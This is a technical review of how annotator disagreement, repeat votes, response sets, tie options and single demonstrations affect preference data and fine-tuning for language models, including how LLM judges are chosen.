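Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule on 360 simulated prompts, 120 for each action. Prompts that called for removing noise had a τ and an α of 0.02. Prompts that called for personalising had a τ of 0.35, and prompts that called for further questions had an α of 0.35. All three groups had the same set of average preferences, so the ordinary votes could not show which action was right. Each prompt received 512 ordinary votes, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of responses with the option to decline.

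With ordinary votes alone, the rule was right a third of the time, no better than chance. Adding repeats made it possible to identify the prompts that needed personalising, but not to distinguish those that needed further questions from noise. With the option alone, the rule identified the prompts that needed further questions but couldn't distinguish those that needed personalising from noise. It identified all three actions reliably only with both repeats and the option.

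This outcome was close to guaranteed. The rules with one extra source of data could each choose only two of the three actions, so they couldn't exceed two thirds. The simulated annotators also followed the theorem's assumptions exactly. The test shows that the algebra is right and that modest samples can be useful, but it used no human annotators.

### What it would cost

The same work gives sample sizes that are enough to choose the right action on every prompt. With $Q$ prompts, a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, and a margin $\Gamma$ by which every true τ and α clears its threshold, it is enough to collect, for each prompt,

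$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{vote}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{decline}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

For a margin of 0.1, 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 11.7. By the formulas, each prompt needs about 37,000 repeat pairs, 150,000 ordinary votes and 2,300 responses with the option to decline. The whole dataset would need about 227 million labels. The 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT could not have supplied 150,000 independent votes on any prompt.

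These worst-case bounds considerably overstate how much data is needed. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the most spread-out data possible, and they require correct results for all 1,000 prompts. If the average vote is already well measured, a normal approximation suggests that about 270 repeat pairs would put τ on the right side of its threshold 95% of the time for one prompt, and that about 1,500 per prompt would do so for all 1,000 prompts at once. The separate ordinary votes are also unnecessary in principle, since every repeat pair already contains two votes.

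For the simulation's 360 prompts and margin of 0.13, the bounds would require about 20,000 repeat pairs and 81,000 ordinary votes per prompt. The simulation used at most 64 repeat pairs and 512 ordinary votes per prompt. These smaller samples were enough because the simulation measured the share of prompts sorted correctly, which allows for some mistakes. With 64 repeat pairs, the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 0.12, so a prompt with a true value of 0.02 would be estimated above the 0.15 threshold roughly one time in seven.

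Even 64 repeat pairs per prompt is far more than developers collect, so they would have to pool prompts. The gap formula makes this fairly easy. Suppose a developer collects four votes on each of 1,000 creative writing requests, two from one annotator on separate occasions and one each from two others. The developer averages the same-annotator and different-annotator disagreement rates over the prompts, then doubles the gap between them. The result estimates the category's average τ, with a standard error of at most about 0.045. The developer has to compare votes within each prompt before averaging, as the gap formula does. Which answer is called A is arbitrary, so averaging the +1 and −1 votes themselves across prompts would be meaningless.

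A pooled result describes the category as a whole, not individual prompts. An average τ of 0.4 could mean moderate persistent disagreement on every prompt, or total division on 40% of the prompts and none on the rest.

### When the assumptions fail

The repeat estimate assumes that an annotator's two votes are independent draws from an unchanged leaning, but memory makes the second vote depend on the first. If half the annotators in world 1 remember their first vote and repeat it, same-person disagreement falls from 42% to 21%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.42 when the true value is zero. A longer wait reduces this problem but gives people time to change. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. Under the theorem's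 assumptions, people can't on average agree more with others than with themselves, so something the two annotators shared must have changed between the sessions, perhaps their understanding of the task.

The fair coin is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose 20% of annotators always prefer A, 20% always prefer B, and 60% have no preference but pick A five times in six because it is longer. The vote is then 70/30 for A, even though the annotators with real preferences are evenly divided. In general, the average vote becomes $\mu + c\alpha$, where $c$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures the bias of the coin. If $c$ is unknown, even the average preference cannot be recovered from ordinary votes. Saravanan and colleagues chose the fair coin because it is the case most favourable to forced choice. Showing the answers in random order corrects for a habit of picking the first answer but not the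 longer one.

Inconsistent judgments may lean in one direction, so it isn't safe to assume that they cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

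There is also an unstated assumption that adding a button doesn't change anyone's underlying response. Survey research gives reason to doubt this. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that adding a "don't know" option can dramatically shift the distribution of answers. Some annotators with a weak but real preference may press the button to avoid having to choose.

### Not knowing who voted

Anonymous votes also hide how strongly people feel. If everyone scores A 0.85 points above B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A 70% of the votes. If three quarters of annotators instead score A 2.64 points above B and the rest score B 10 points above A, A still gets 70% of the votes, but B's average score is about half a point higher than A's.

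Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that when annotators belong to at least two hidden types, no method can learn from anonymous votes which answer has the higher average score. They analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With hidden types, DPO ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. They argue that similar conclusions hold for RLHF.

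The result can be an answer that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of reader loves long summaries, a second loves short ones and a third slightly prefers medium length. Long and short have the highest average scores, but DPO ranks medium first, which beats each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer included. Across 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, they found that a different mix of alternatives could change the ranking in 306 cases and the top choice in 136, even with unlimited votes.

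Linking labels from the same person also helps, and nobody has to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of labels, each pair from one annotator but on different prompts, to predict how a single person would vote on any two comparisons. Entering the same comparison twice then gives the covariance that a real repeat would measure, which they use to correct DPO for the spread of opinion. This is a form of pooling, so it depends on how well the model generalises from one prompt to another. In a small synthetic test with three types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, and the corrected version moved to the answers with the highest average score.

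Finding out which groups exist is a further step. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way comparisons alone can be insufficient to separate hidden groups and that richer feedback is necessary. Saravanan and colleagues see the two results as complementary because repeats show that stable differences exist, and richer responses such as rankings can then show how those differences are structured.

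Shirali and colleagues show that if one annotator of every type votes on every pair, the unanimous votes are enough to learn the average score. With two types, the odds that both pick A rather than both pick B are the product of their separate odds, and under Bradley–Terry that product depends only on the sum of their score gaps. They tested this by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B on data relabelled by three simulated annotator types, each with a different length preference. Reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for those trained on anonymous labels.

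But they also proved that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. Those votes are discarded because they would distort the average, not because they are errors. A developer who can tell which annotators belong to which type can use those votes by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but this requires more training and storage.

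## What can be learned from one correct answer when several exist

Before training on people's votes between answers, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which people write an answer to each prompt and training makes those answers more probable. This data contains no rejected answers, so it doesn't mark any other good answer as worse, but it also doesn't show which other answers would have been acceptable. If an annotator replies "Peru" to "Name one Spanish-speaking country", a model can't tell from this example that Chile is also correct and Brazil is not.

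In the theory of this problem, a learner reads a prompt $x$, gives one answer and makes a mistake if that answer is outside the set $S$ of acceptable answers. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns a set of acceptable answers to every prompt, and the learner starts with a known class of hypotheses. The learner gets no credit for variety, so a model that says "Peru" every time makes no mistakes when "Peru" is in $S$. The theory therefore covers how to avoid errors when many answers are right, but not how to keep a model giving several of them.

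### Three kinds of feedback

Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare learners that get different feedback after each answer.

| What the learner sees after answering | Regret over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | Can grow in proportion to $T$ |
| One correct answer, and whether its own answer was correct | Grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ |
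| The whole set of correct answers | Grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, and stays constant for some classes |

Supervised fine-tuning provides the first kind. The second becomes available when a user, an annotator or a program also checks what the model wrote.

Regret compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the class, chosen with hindsight:

$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_t \notin S_t] \;-\; \min_{h}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[h(x_t) \neq S_t]$$

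The first sum counts the learner's mistakes, and the second counts the rounds in which the hypothesis's set was wrong. The comparison favors the learner because it needs only one correct answer, while a hypothesis has to match the whole set.

If some hypothesis is right about every prompt, the second sum is zero and one correct answer per prompt is enough to learn from. With a finite class of $N$ hypotheses, a good learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes however long it runs, or at most nine for 1,000 hypotheses. When no hypothesis fits perfectly, the three kinds of feedback lead to different results.

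### Nine hundred people who want a drink

Pour and colleagues prove the gap with a class of three hypotheses about a single prompt. If the possible answers are, say, coffee, tea and juice, each hypothesis accepts two and excludes the third.

Suppose 900 people ask for a drink suggestion. About 300 would accept only juice, and the rest would accept either coffee or tea but not juice. After each suggestion, the learner sees one drink that the person would have accepted. The juice drinkers name juice, and the others name coffee or tea equally often, so each drink comes up about 300 times. The learner would see the same counts if coffee or tea were the drink accepted alone and the other two were interchangeable.

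The best policy never suggests juice and fails about 300 times. But the learner can't determine which drink to avoid. Whatever its strategy, it suggests some drink at least 300 times on average. If that drink is the odd one out, those suggestions fail two thirds of the time and the rest fail one third of the time, so the learner averages at least 400 mistakes. Its regret is then at least 100, or $T/9$ in general, and the regret per round doesn't fall with more rounds.

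Now let each person also say whether the learner's own suggestion was acceptable. People accept juice a third of the time and the other drinks two thirds of the time, so a few dozen suggestions of each will usually reveal the odd one. For any class, Pour and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than a constant times

$$\sqrt{d\,|Y|\,T\log T}$$

Here $|Y|$ is the number of possible answers, and $d$ is the number of mistakes the same feedback would allow if some hypothesis were perfect. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the bound, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. The number of possible answers matters because each check gives information about only one of them.

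A learner that sees every person's whole set does better still, making fewer than 302 mistakes on average, compared with at least 400 from single examples. It starts each hypothesis at a weight of 1 and picks an answer with probability proportional to the total weight of the hypotheses that accept it. After a mistake, it doubles the weight of every hypothesis that matched the revealed set. After a correct answer, it halves the weight of every hypothesis that didn't match. Each weight therefore equals 2 raised to the learner's regret against that hypothesis. The average total weight never rises above its starting value of 3, so the average regret is at most $\log_2 3$, about 1.6.

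Constant regret depends on how much the hypotheses overlap. The proof covers finite classes in which, for any two hypotheses, the number of answers that only the first allows is at most half the total number that the second allows. In the drinks example, each hypothesis allows two answers and differs from each of the others by one, so the condition holds. If every hypothesis allows only one answer, the condition fails, and the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ even with full feedback.

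### Why making the shown answers likely can fail

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that supervised fine-tuning means learning from one correct answer per question when several exist. The standard method, maximum likelihood, makes the example answers as probable as possible under the model. They prove that maximum likelihood can fail even when every example is correct and there are only two hypotheses to choose from.

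In the paper's first case, every prompt has the possible answers 0 and 1. The two hypotheses are that only 0 is correct and that both answers are correct. The first is true, so every training example shows 0. Likelihood depends only on the prompts in the training data, so a policy that answers 0 on those and 1 everywhere else fits the data perfectly. This policy is allowed under the second hypothesis, but with 1,000 examples and 100,000 equally common prompts, it is right at most 1% of the time.

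Allowing only one policy per hypothesis, which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that the hypothesis accepts, does not prevent failure, as the second case shows with a single prompt. The first hypothesis accepts an answer $y^*$ and 99 others. The second, which is true, accepts $y^*$ and 100 answers that the first rejects. The demonstrator always writes $y^*$. The first policy gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/100 and the second gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the first, however many examples there are. That policy is wrong 99% of the time, even though every example contained a correct answer.

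Both cases are artificial. In the first, the theorem shows only that some best-fitting policy fails, and a real network trained on a thousand zeros would probably keep answering 0. The second requires the policy to spread its probability evenly, whereas a language model can put nearly all of it on $y^*$. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee that a model which fits the written answers will be correct on new prompts, but they don't imply that ordinary fine-tuning will fail.

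Maximum likelihood has a guarantee when the demonstrator's habits belong to a small known class, because the model can then learn to copy them. But learning which correct answer a particular person would choose can be much harder than learning what is correct. If every answer to every prompt is right, for example, a learner needs no examples to be correct, but if there are infinitely many prompts, no finite number of examples lets it reproduce the demonstrator's choices on all of them. Joshi and colleagues conclude that copying is the wrong goal. Even on questions without a consensus, they would rather a model give a fuller answer that conveys the uncertainty than match the proportions of answers in some population.

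### Learning without copying

Their alternative keeps a weight on each hypothesis, starting at 1, and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. Then it sees one correct answer and updates every hypothesis:

- if the hypothesis rejects the shown answer, its weight becomes zero;
- if it accepts both the shown answer and the learner's own, its weight stays the same;
- if it accepts the shown answer but rejects the learner's own, its weight doubles.

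Suppose three hypotheses accept {A, B}, {B, C} and {C} respectively, and each starts with a weight of 1. B and C tie with a total weight of 2 each, and the learner happens to say B. The shown answer is C. The first hypothesis drops out, the second stays at 1 and the third rises to 2. If the third is true, B was a mistake, and the true hypothesis gained weight even though nobody told the learner that B was wrong.

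The proof tracks the total weight of the hypotheses, which starts at $N$. The learner's answer has the most weight, so the hypotheses that double can't outweigh the ones that drop out, and the total never rises above $N$. The true hypothesis never drops out, and it doubles at every mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed $N$, so $M$ is at most $\log_2 N$. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the surviving hypotheses can do far worse, making at least 499 mistakes for some classes of 1,000 hypotheses.

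In both cases where maximum likelihood fails, the method is right from the first round, because the demonstrator's answer is the only one that is correct under both hypotheses. But the method is computationally demanding. A direct implementation stores a weight for every hypothesis, and a network with $n$ parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to $2^{32n}$ hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could be practical, but they leave open whether these would outperform ordinary fine-tuning on a language model.

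### Learning from a fixed dataset

Developers typically collect a dataset before training on it. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) analyse this setting in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*. They find that one correct answer per question can be much less informative than the full set of correct answers, or even than only checks of whether answers are correct.

One of their classes has three answers, as in this medical example. Annotators write replies for patients who need one of two drugs, and they always name a drug. In the first case, only one drug suits each patient, in a pattern the learner can't predict, but "ask a pharmacist" is also always acceptable. In the second case, both drugs suit every patient, and "ask a pharmacist" is useless because the users are pharmacists. The written replies can be the same unpredictable mixture of the two drugs in both cases.

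A learner that always names a drug is wrong about half the time on new patients in the first world, and one that always says "ask a pharmacist" is wrong every time in the second. The best compromise is to give the pharmacist answer a third of the time, which makes the learner wrong a third of the time in both worlds. More examples don't help, but a single check does, because the learner can say "ask a pharmacist" once and find out whether it was acceptable. If it was, the learner can keep giving that answer, and if not, it can name either drug.

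A demonstrator can keep choosing answers that several hypotheses accept. The examples then fit all of those hypotheses, so the learner has to find answers that every one of them accepts. Hanneke and colleagues show that if no prompt has more than $\ell$ correct answers, a class is learnable from one correct answer per prompt exactly when the overlaps of up to $\ell + 1$ of its hypotheses are learnable from full sets of correct answers.

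Even for learnable classes, learning from single examples can take much more data. To halve its error, a learner with full sets of correct answers needs about twice as much data. With single examples it may need $2^\ell$ times as much, where $\ell$ is the number of correct answers, which is four times for two answers and about a thousand times for ten. This is the worst case, and some classes of similar complexity need no more data with single examples than with full sets. The faster result of Joshi and colleagues is consistent with this because it applies to finite classes, and the hard classes here are infinite.

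The drinks problem occurs again when no hypothesis fits perfectly. With the same three hypotheses, the error rate of a learner restricted to single examples can remain at least 1/9 above the benchmark, however large the dataset is.

### Returning more than one answer

A learner can also return several answers to a prompt instead of choosing one. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, let the model do this and score it on its best answer. Each training example still contains only one demonstrated answer, which may be wrong.

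Suppose only one of two answers is correct and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. A learner that must come within one percentage point of the demonstrator's accuracy needs on the order of 10,000 examples to find out which answer is more common, while a learner that may return both answers needs none. More generally, allowing two answers instead of one reduces the number of examples needed for an accuracy gap of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. Further answers help less, since going from two to sixteen only divides the part of that number that depends on the number of hypotheses by about four. Even that reduction can disappear if the answers have to do well under every plausible standard at once.

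The learner needs fewer examples here because it no longer identifies the right answer, so someone else has to choose it. This is harmless when the choice is between coffee and tea. If one of two drugs is dangerous, a reply that offers both is useful only to a reader who knows which one is dangerous. Chakraborty and Ma assume that a reply is judged by its best answer, and they leave open how much would be lost if the person choosing were unreliable.

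### When a check is worth more than another example

These results suggest spending part of a developer's annotation budget on having annotators judge whether the model's own answers are acceptable, rather than write more answers. In the drinks and pharmacist examples, more written answers don't help, but a few checks solve the problem. A check shows whether an answer is acceptable, as verifiable rewards already do for mathematics, while a preference vote does not.

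The advantage isn't universal. If a small class contains a hypothesis that is exactly right, a learner already makes few mistakes with single examples. Learning from checks alone can also be slow, since the learner may have to try many wrong answers before it finds a right one. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for finite answer lists, the same classes are learnable from checks alone as from full sets, but their bound on the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the list. Where the list is short, annotators may be able to supply the whole set (a later section covers how).

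An essay prompt has too many possible answers for the square-root bound to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 pieces, and the bound is meaningless until the number of rounds exceeds that. A developer could reduce the number by counting functionally equivalent answers as one, or by checking required parts such as a date separately. The number of correct essays also has no obvious limit. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no complexity measure of the usual kind can separate the learnable classes from the rest. Some of those classes are still learnable, but the theory has no general test to identify them.

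Nobody can write down the class of hypotheses about what makes an essay good, either. A network defines such a class implicitly, but for a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, the logarithmic bound allows 32 billion mistakes, so it gives no guarantee for a dataset of human-written answers.

Demonstrators also make errors. In the strict version of the method from Joshi and colleagues, a single incorrect example permanently eliminates the true hypothesis. A less strict version only lowers that hypothesis's weight, but its guarantee is weaker. With enough data, the model does nearly as well as the demonstrator, so if annotators answer 10% of prompts incorrectly, the model may too.

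Checks can also be wrong. If people in the drinks example misreport a third of their verdicts at random, the odd drink's acceptance rate rises from 33% to 44%, and that of the others falls from 67% to 56%. The learner can still find the odd drink, but it needs roughly ten times as many checks. With moral advice, though, annotators may reject the same reply for stable reasons of their own, so more checks or votes can't settle whether it belongs in the acceptable set.

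## Asking annotators for every acceptable answer

When a prompt has only a few possible answers, a developer can ask annotators to mark every answer they find acceptable instead of only the best one. The answers one annotator marks form a response set. Other labelling tasks add a tie button, an "unsure" button or a rating scale, each of which records information that a forced choice loses.

| Task | What the developer learns | What stays hidden, or what it costs |
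|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which answer the annotator picks | Whether the other answer was acceptable |
| Tie option | Whether the annotator sees a clear winner | Whether tied answers are both good or both bad |
| "Unsure" option | Whether the annotator feels able to judge | Whether the doubt comes from ignorance or from two good answers |
| Rating of each answer | How good each answer is on a fixed scale | Annotators use the scale differently |
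| Response set | Which answers the annotator accepts | Which accepted answer they like best; they must also consider every option |

Annotators can also attach probabilities to several options, as they did with images for *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022). But someone who is 60% sure that a picture shows a deer and 40% sure that it shows a horse still thinks only one label is right, so giving a label some probability isn't the same as judging it acceptable. The researchers also warn that "50%" may mean different things to different people. They suggest saving the method for the images most likely to benefit, because it takes annotators a long time.

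Rating many answers takes much less time than comparing them in pairs. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways, spending about 7 hours on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons. A single judgment took roughly 7 seconds for a rating and 8.5 for a comparison, but comparing required many more judgments. The 50 paintings in each category make 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts compared 612 of them. A response set needs one judgment per answer, so the time it takes grows with the number of answers, as it does for ratings.

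The experts agreed more often when they compared paintings directly, though. All five agreed on 42.4% of the pairs, versus 28.7% when the researchers converted their ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs. One reason is that the experts used the scale differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5.

### How a response set becomes a vote

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when annotators who find several options reasonable have to pick one. In their full model, each annotator has a stable response set, which contains the options they would endorse every time if they worked carefully. A lapse of attention can change the set they have in mind. A forced choice then makes them pick one option from it. In matrix form,

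$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ lists the share of annotators with each stable response set. The matrix $E$ gives the probability that someone with a given stable set ends up with each possible set after lapses, and $F$ gives the probability that they then pick each option. The result, $O$, is the share of votes for each option.

Take the 70/30 split, and list the sets in the order "only A", "only B", "both". Suppose nobody makes mistakes, so $E$ changes nothing, and people who accept both answers toss a fair coin. Then

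$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The votes on the left and right are identical. On the left, 40% of annotators accept only A and 60% accept both A and B, so 60% find B acceptable. On the right, 70% accept only A and 30% accept only B, so 30% find B acceptable.

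Now suppose A is coffee and B is tea, and everyone accepts both, but 70% of people always choose coffee and 30% always choose tea. The last column of $F$ becomes 0.7 and 0.3, and the vote is again 70/30, although 100% accept B. Asking the same people twice would show strong, persistent disagreement, and few would press a tie button because they all have a favourite. To learn that everyone accepts tea, a developer would have to ask which answers are acceptable.

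Response sets don't remove lapses. If, in the first population, one in ten of the people who accept both answers overlooks B, the share of annotators who tick B falls from 60% to 54%, and the forced-choice vote moves to 73/27.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, proves that even without lapses, votes reveal the response sets only if the task has a separate option for every possible set. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it has a "maybe" option and tells annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Comparing two answers to a prompt would take four buttons, labelled "only A", "only B", "both" and "neither". An "unsure" button is a poor substitute. In Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, "no" and "unsure" share one option, so a developer can't separate undecided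 annotators from those who saw nothing toxic.

The model assumes that all annotators are equally likely to lapse, and that everyone with the same response set picks from it with the same probabilities. The coffee and tea drinkers violate the second assumption. The formula still gives the right vote if $F$ is an average over the people who took part, but that average would change with a different group.

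### Choosing a judge model

Developers increasingly replace annotators with a judge, a language model that rates answers. They usually choose one by comparing each candidate's ratings with the majority vote of several people. Guerdan and colleagues give an example of why this can go wrong, which works as follows if the options are "toxic" and "not toxic".

| | Picks "toxic" in a forced choice | Considers "toxic" a reasonable label |
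|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% |
| Judge 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Judge 2 | 50% | 50% |

The 10% of people who accept both labels pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. Judge 1 looks perfect because it reproduces the human votes exactly. But if the developer removes a comment whenever at least half of people would reasonably call it toxic, Judge 1 keeps a comment that people would remove. Judge 2 makes the right decision, although its forced choices match the human votes less well.

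For their main experiments, Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The conventionally chosen judge performed as much as 31% worse than the one they chose with response sets. (The earlier version's abstract gives 34%, from five models and toxicity alone.)

A preprint version describes tests of eight models on tasks covering properties such as toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency, with 200 items per task. The researchers wrote two prompts for each task, one that asked for a single option and one with the instruction "Select ALL options that could reasonably apply", and sampled each model's answers ten times per item. They ranked the models by several measures of agreement with people. Some compare majority choices, such as the hit rate (how often they match) and Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance). Others compare the full spread of votes.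 The researchers recommend a measure that averages the squared differences between the share of people whose answers include each option and the share of the model's answers that include it.

The researchers tested each ranking on two jobs, deciding which outputs to suppress and estimating how many outputs have a property. On fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one vote-based measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many outputs were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error, on a scale with a maximum of 1. On SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge came first in the vote-based and job-based rankings.

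These results depend on simulated human responses. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers varied an assumed probability that someone who picked the negative option (such as "not fluent") would also have ticked the positive one. They took the range from the models, whose probabilities on fluency ran from about 10% to 53%. The 31% loss therefore assumes what people would tick, and measuring the real loss would require collecting response sets from people.

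When the assumed probability was below about 20 to 30%, choosing judges by KL divergence, which compares the full spread of votes, worked almost as well as using the response-set measure. The preprint is inconsistent about which of two forms of KL divergence works better, so a developer would have to test both.

A developer with existing forced-choice data may not need to relabel all of it. In the simulation, one or two hundred items with both forced-choice and response-set labels were enough to estimate how response sets convert to forced choices. Judges chosen with the corrected data were then nearly as good as those chosen with complete response sets. This relied on the conversion being the same for every item, which is plausible when the options are always "toxic" and "not toxic". In preference data, the content of options A and B changes from pair to pair, so a conversion estimated on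 some pairs may not fit others.

### From ticks to training labels

To turn many response sets into one set-valued label, a developer can count how many annotators accept each answer and keep every answer above a threshold. These are the results for the three populations that split 70/30 in a forced choice:

| Population | Accept A | Accept B | Label at 20% | Label at 50% | Label at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
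| 40% only A, 60% both | 100% | 60% | A and B | A and B | A |
| 70% only A, 30% only B | 70% | 30% | A and B | A | None |
| Everyone accepts both | 100% | 100% | A and B | A and B | A and B |

At 20%, the label includes answers that only a minority accepts. This is sensible for drinks, but if 30% of annotators sincerely believe that Colombia is the largest Spanish-speaking country, the label also includes "Colombia". At 50%, the label excludes that mistake, and also any moral view that fewer than half of annotators find reasonable. At 80%, the first population produces the label "only A", and training would again push the model away from B, which most annotators accepted. The second population produces an empty label, which at least shows the developer that neither answer has broad support.

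No threshold can separate common mistakes from minority views. Guerdan and colleagues call the threshold a policy decision, and a developer could reasonably set it low for creative requests and high for medical ones.

The number of annotators limits the choice of threshold. With five annotators, a 20% threshold requires only one tick. If each annotator has a 5% chance of ticking an unacceptable answer by accident, about 23% of unacceptable answers get into the label. A 50% threshold requires three ticks and lets in about 0.1%. These figures assume that annotators make these mistakes independently, which they would not do when an unacceptable answer is misleadingly plausible.

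Dividing each annotator's single vote equally among the answers they tick would lose the information the extra ticks add. This is a common way of averaging, and *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), which let annotators choose several labels, uses it. If a developer does this with the first population in the table, the 60% who accept both answers give half a vote to each, and the totals are 70% for A and 30% for B. The second population gives the same totals. Counting a full tick for every accepted answer keeps the two populations distinct.

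### Will annotators tick everything?

The available evidence suggests that people tick too few boxes more often than too many, although ticking every box is an easy way to finish a task and gives a developer no useful information. In the same language study, annotators chose just one label in 83% of their responses, even though they could choose more. Most of the variation came from differences between people rather than from individuals who saw several labels as possible. The annotators also wrote explanations, which may have discouraged extra ticks.

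Survey research has found the same tendency. Callegaro, Murakami and colleagues (2015), in *Yes–no answers versus check-all in self-administered modes*, reviewed experiments that compared tick lists with separate yes-or-no questions about each item. People endorsed items 1.42 times as often when asked about each one separately. Pew Research Center (2019) gives a reason to trust the higher numbers on some topics, which is that people are more likely to hide addiction treatment than to invent it. That argument is weaker for judgments about answers, because an annotator might say "yes" to a mediocre answer to be agreeable.

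The format affects which threshold makes sense. If a tick list draws only 70% of the approvals that separate questions would (1 divided by 1.42), an answer that everyone would accept when asked directly gets ticks from 70% of annotators, and an 80% threshold excludes it. Pew Research Center has a policy of asking about each item separately in its online surveys whenever possible, although this takes respondents longer and requires more scrolling or more screens. (Survey researchers call this format "forced choice", which has a different meaning in preference labelling.)

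Payment can also discourage careless ticks. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (2015) gives a payment rule based on test questions with known answers. On each question, a worker earns 1 point if the correct option is among their ticks, plus $\sigma$ points for every option they leave blank. Ticking an option that the worker believes has probability $p$ of being correct gains $p$ points on average and gives up $\sigma$, so workers maximize their expected points by ticking exactly the options with $p$ above $\sigma$.

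Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 and a worker gives four options probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3%. Ticking only the first earns 1.2 points on average, ticking the first two earns 1.3, and ticking all four earns 1.0. However, the rule assumes each test question has one correct option, so it rewards workers for honestly reporting their uncertainty about which option that is. To use the idea to collect every acceptable answer, a developer would need test questions whose acceptable answers are all known, such as "Name one Spanish-speaking country", and no such list exists for a request to write a poem.

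### When nobody can list the answers

The framework from Guerdan and colleagues covers only tasks with a fixed list of options, and even a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets. One of their datasets had only eight ratings per item, so they reduced its scale to two options. A developer who needs only a set-valued label can avoid much of this problem by estimating how many people accept each answer instead of how common every combination is.

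For an essay or a poem, annotators can judge a sample of answers. Suppose a developer generates eight poems for the same prompt and asks annotators whether each one is acceptable. This requires eight judgments per annotator, while comparing every pair would require 28.

The resulting label covers only the eight poems that annotators saw. Training that treats any other poem as rejected would repeat the original mistake. Samples from the current model also tend to miss acceptable answers that the model rarely gives. Annotators can write some of these, and the developer can add answers from other models.

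### When a tie hides a real difference

Adding a tie button is the easiest alternative to forced choice, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that ties are not noise. Several annotators who all choose "tie" are indifferent between A and B, which is different from being split over which is better.

Many developers would lose this information by discarding the ties. Suppose 40 annotators choose A, none choose B and 60 press the tie button. Without the ties, the record is 40 to 0, which looks like a unanimous vote. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, the result is 70 to 30. *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in mazes and puzzles, found no consistent difference between dropping ties and counting them as halves. But a program with access to the true outcome gave the preferences there, so dropping a tie removed the whole pair, rather than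 removing the votes of an indifferent majority from a pair that stayed in the data.

The objection to tie buttons is that annotators may use them to avoid fine judgments, and the experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* who called the most ties did agree least with the consensus. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests this more directly with a model judge. When the judge scored answers one at a time, 59.8% of pairs tied, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the two answers directly, only 3.9% tied. The separate scores did hide real differences, because on the 3,662 pairs where they tied but the reference standard ranked one answer higher, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

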